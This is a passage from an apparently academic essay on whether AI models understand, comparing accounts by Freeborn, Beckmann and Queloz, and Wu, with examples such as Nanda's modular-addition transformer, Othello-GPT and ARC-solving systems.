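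Even in Freeborn's own example, it is hard to separate what the model does from what the investigator does. A small network learns to assign a number to each point in space, and the points where the number is zero form a ring-shaped surface. A separate program extracts the surface, and a formula then counts its holes. In the main description, Freeborn treats these steps as part of the system that understands that the surface has one hole, but a footnote calls the extraction program a tool of the human investigator. If the footnote is right, the network doesn't work out the number of holes by itself. Freeborn also leaves language models for separate treatment, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language and then whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

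Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects the many ways a thing can appear, as a model's direction for the Golden Gate Bridge does. State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts, which can be fixed, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, or changing, such as the position in a game of Othello. In principled understanding, the highest tier, a model replaces memorised cases with a rule that generates them.

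Their main example of the top tier is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. At first it memorised the training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it became almost perfect on new pairs. It had learned to treat the numbers as rotations of a circle. Its score for each possible answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$ is roughly proportional to

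$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ runs over five frequencies. The sum is greatest when $a + b - c$ is a multiple of 113, so for 55 and 71 the network answers 13.

These tiers don't correspond to URM. The network has a general rule but can't modify it even slightly, because no input could make it divide by 114 instead of 113. Othello-GPT is one tier lower, yet it constantly revises its representation of the board. Beckmann and Queloz partly account for this by distinguishing crystallised understanding, in which a model applies a principle learned in training, from fluid understanding, in which it finds a new one while running.

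Wu's earlier paper, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), sets a stricter standard than any of these accounts. It defines a content-manipulable representation as one that stands for something in particular, that the system uses in ways sensitive to what it stands for, and that can be wrong in a way the system's own organisation registers as a failure. Wu contrasts this with a statistical encoding, whose use depends only on its position in a space of learned regularities, and argues that language models haven't clearly moved from statistical encodings to content-manipulable representations.

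Interventions are relevant to the second mark, but they can't easily separate the two cases, because any edit that changes what an activation represents also changes its position. The third mark requires the model itself to detect the mistake, which goes beyond Harding's test for misrepresentation, where the experimenter decides which label is correct.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* takes a more practical approach. It asks which operations a representation supports, and lists what each kind of success does and doesn't establish:

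| What researchers have shown | What it supports | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations, and this affects what it does | It can recognise that thing in similar cases | It can learn to recognise new things |
| It applies a rule or structure correctly | It can classify and infer in new cases within the same domain | It could have discovered that rule or structure |
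| It learns new rules from complete descriptions | It can learn when someone states the rule | It can learn the rule from examples |
| It learns new rules from examples | It can learn from suitable evidence | It can choose which evidence to collect |
| It keeps and reuses what it has learned | It can do so over similar interruptions | It can build up knowledge over longer periods |

Wu doesn't intend the rows as a ranking. A system might keep a map for years without being able to make one, and another might make a good map but lose it when its memory resets.

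The successful edits to Othello-GPT belong in the second row. Prompts that begin "Imagine that ..." are closer to the third, because the user states the change. The random-walk experiments are relevant to the fourth, because the model had to infer the graph's connections from examples. But models have difficulty using those representations for anything else, which limits how much credit they should get for the inference.

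Wu also asks whether the language model or the larger system deserves credit for a success. Some systems for solving ARC puzzles, which give a few examples of an unstated rule, use a language model to propose rules as short computer programs. Other software runs these programs on the examples and selects one that fits. Success shows that the whole system can find a new rule, but not that the language model could do so alone.
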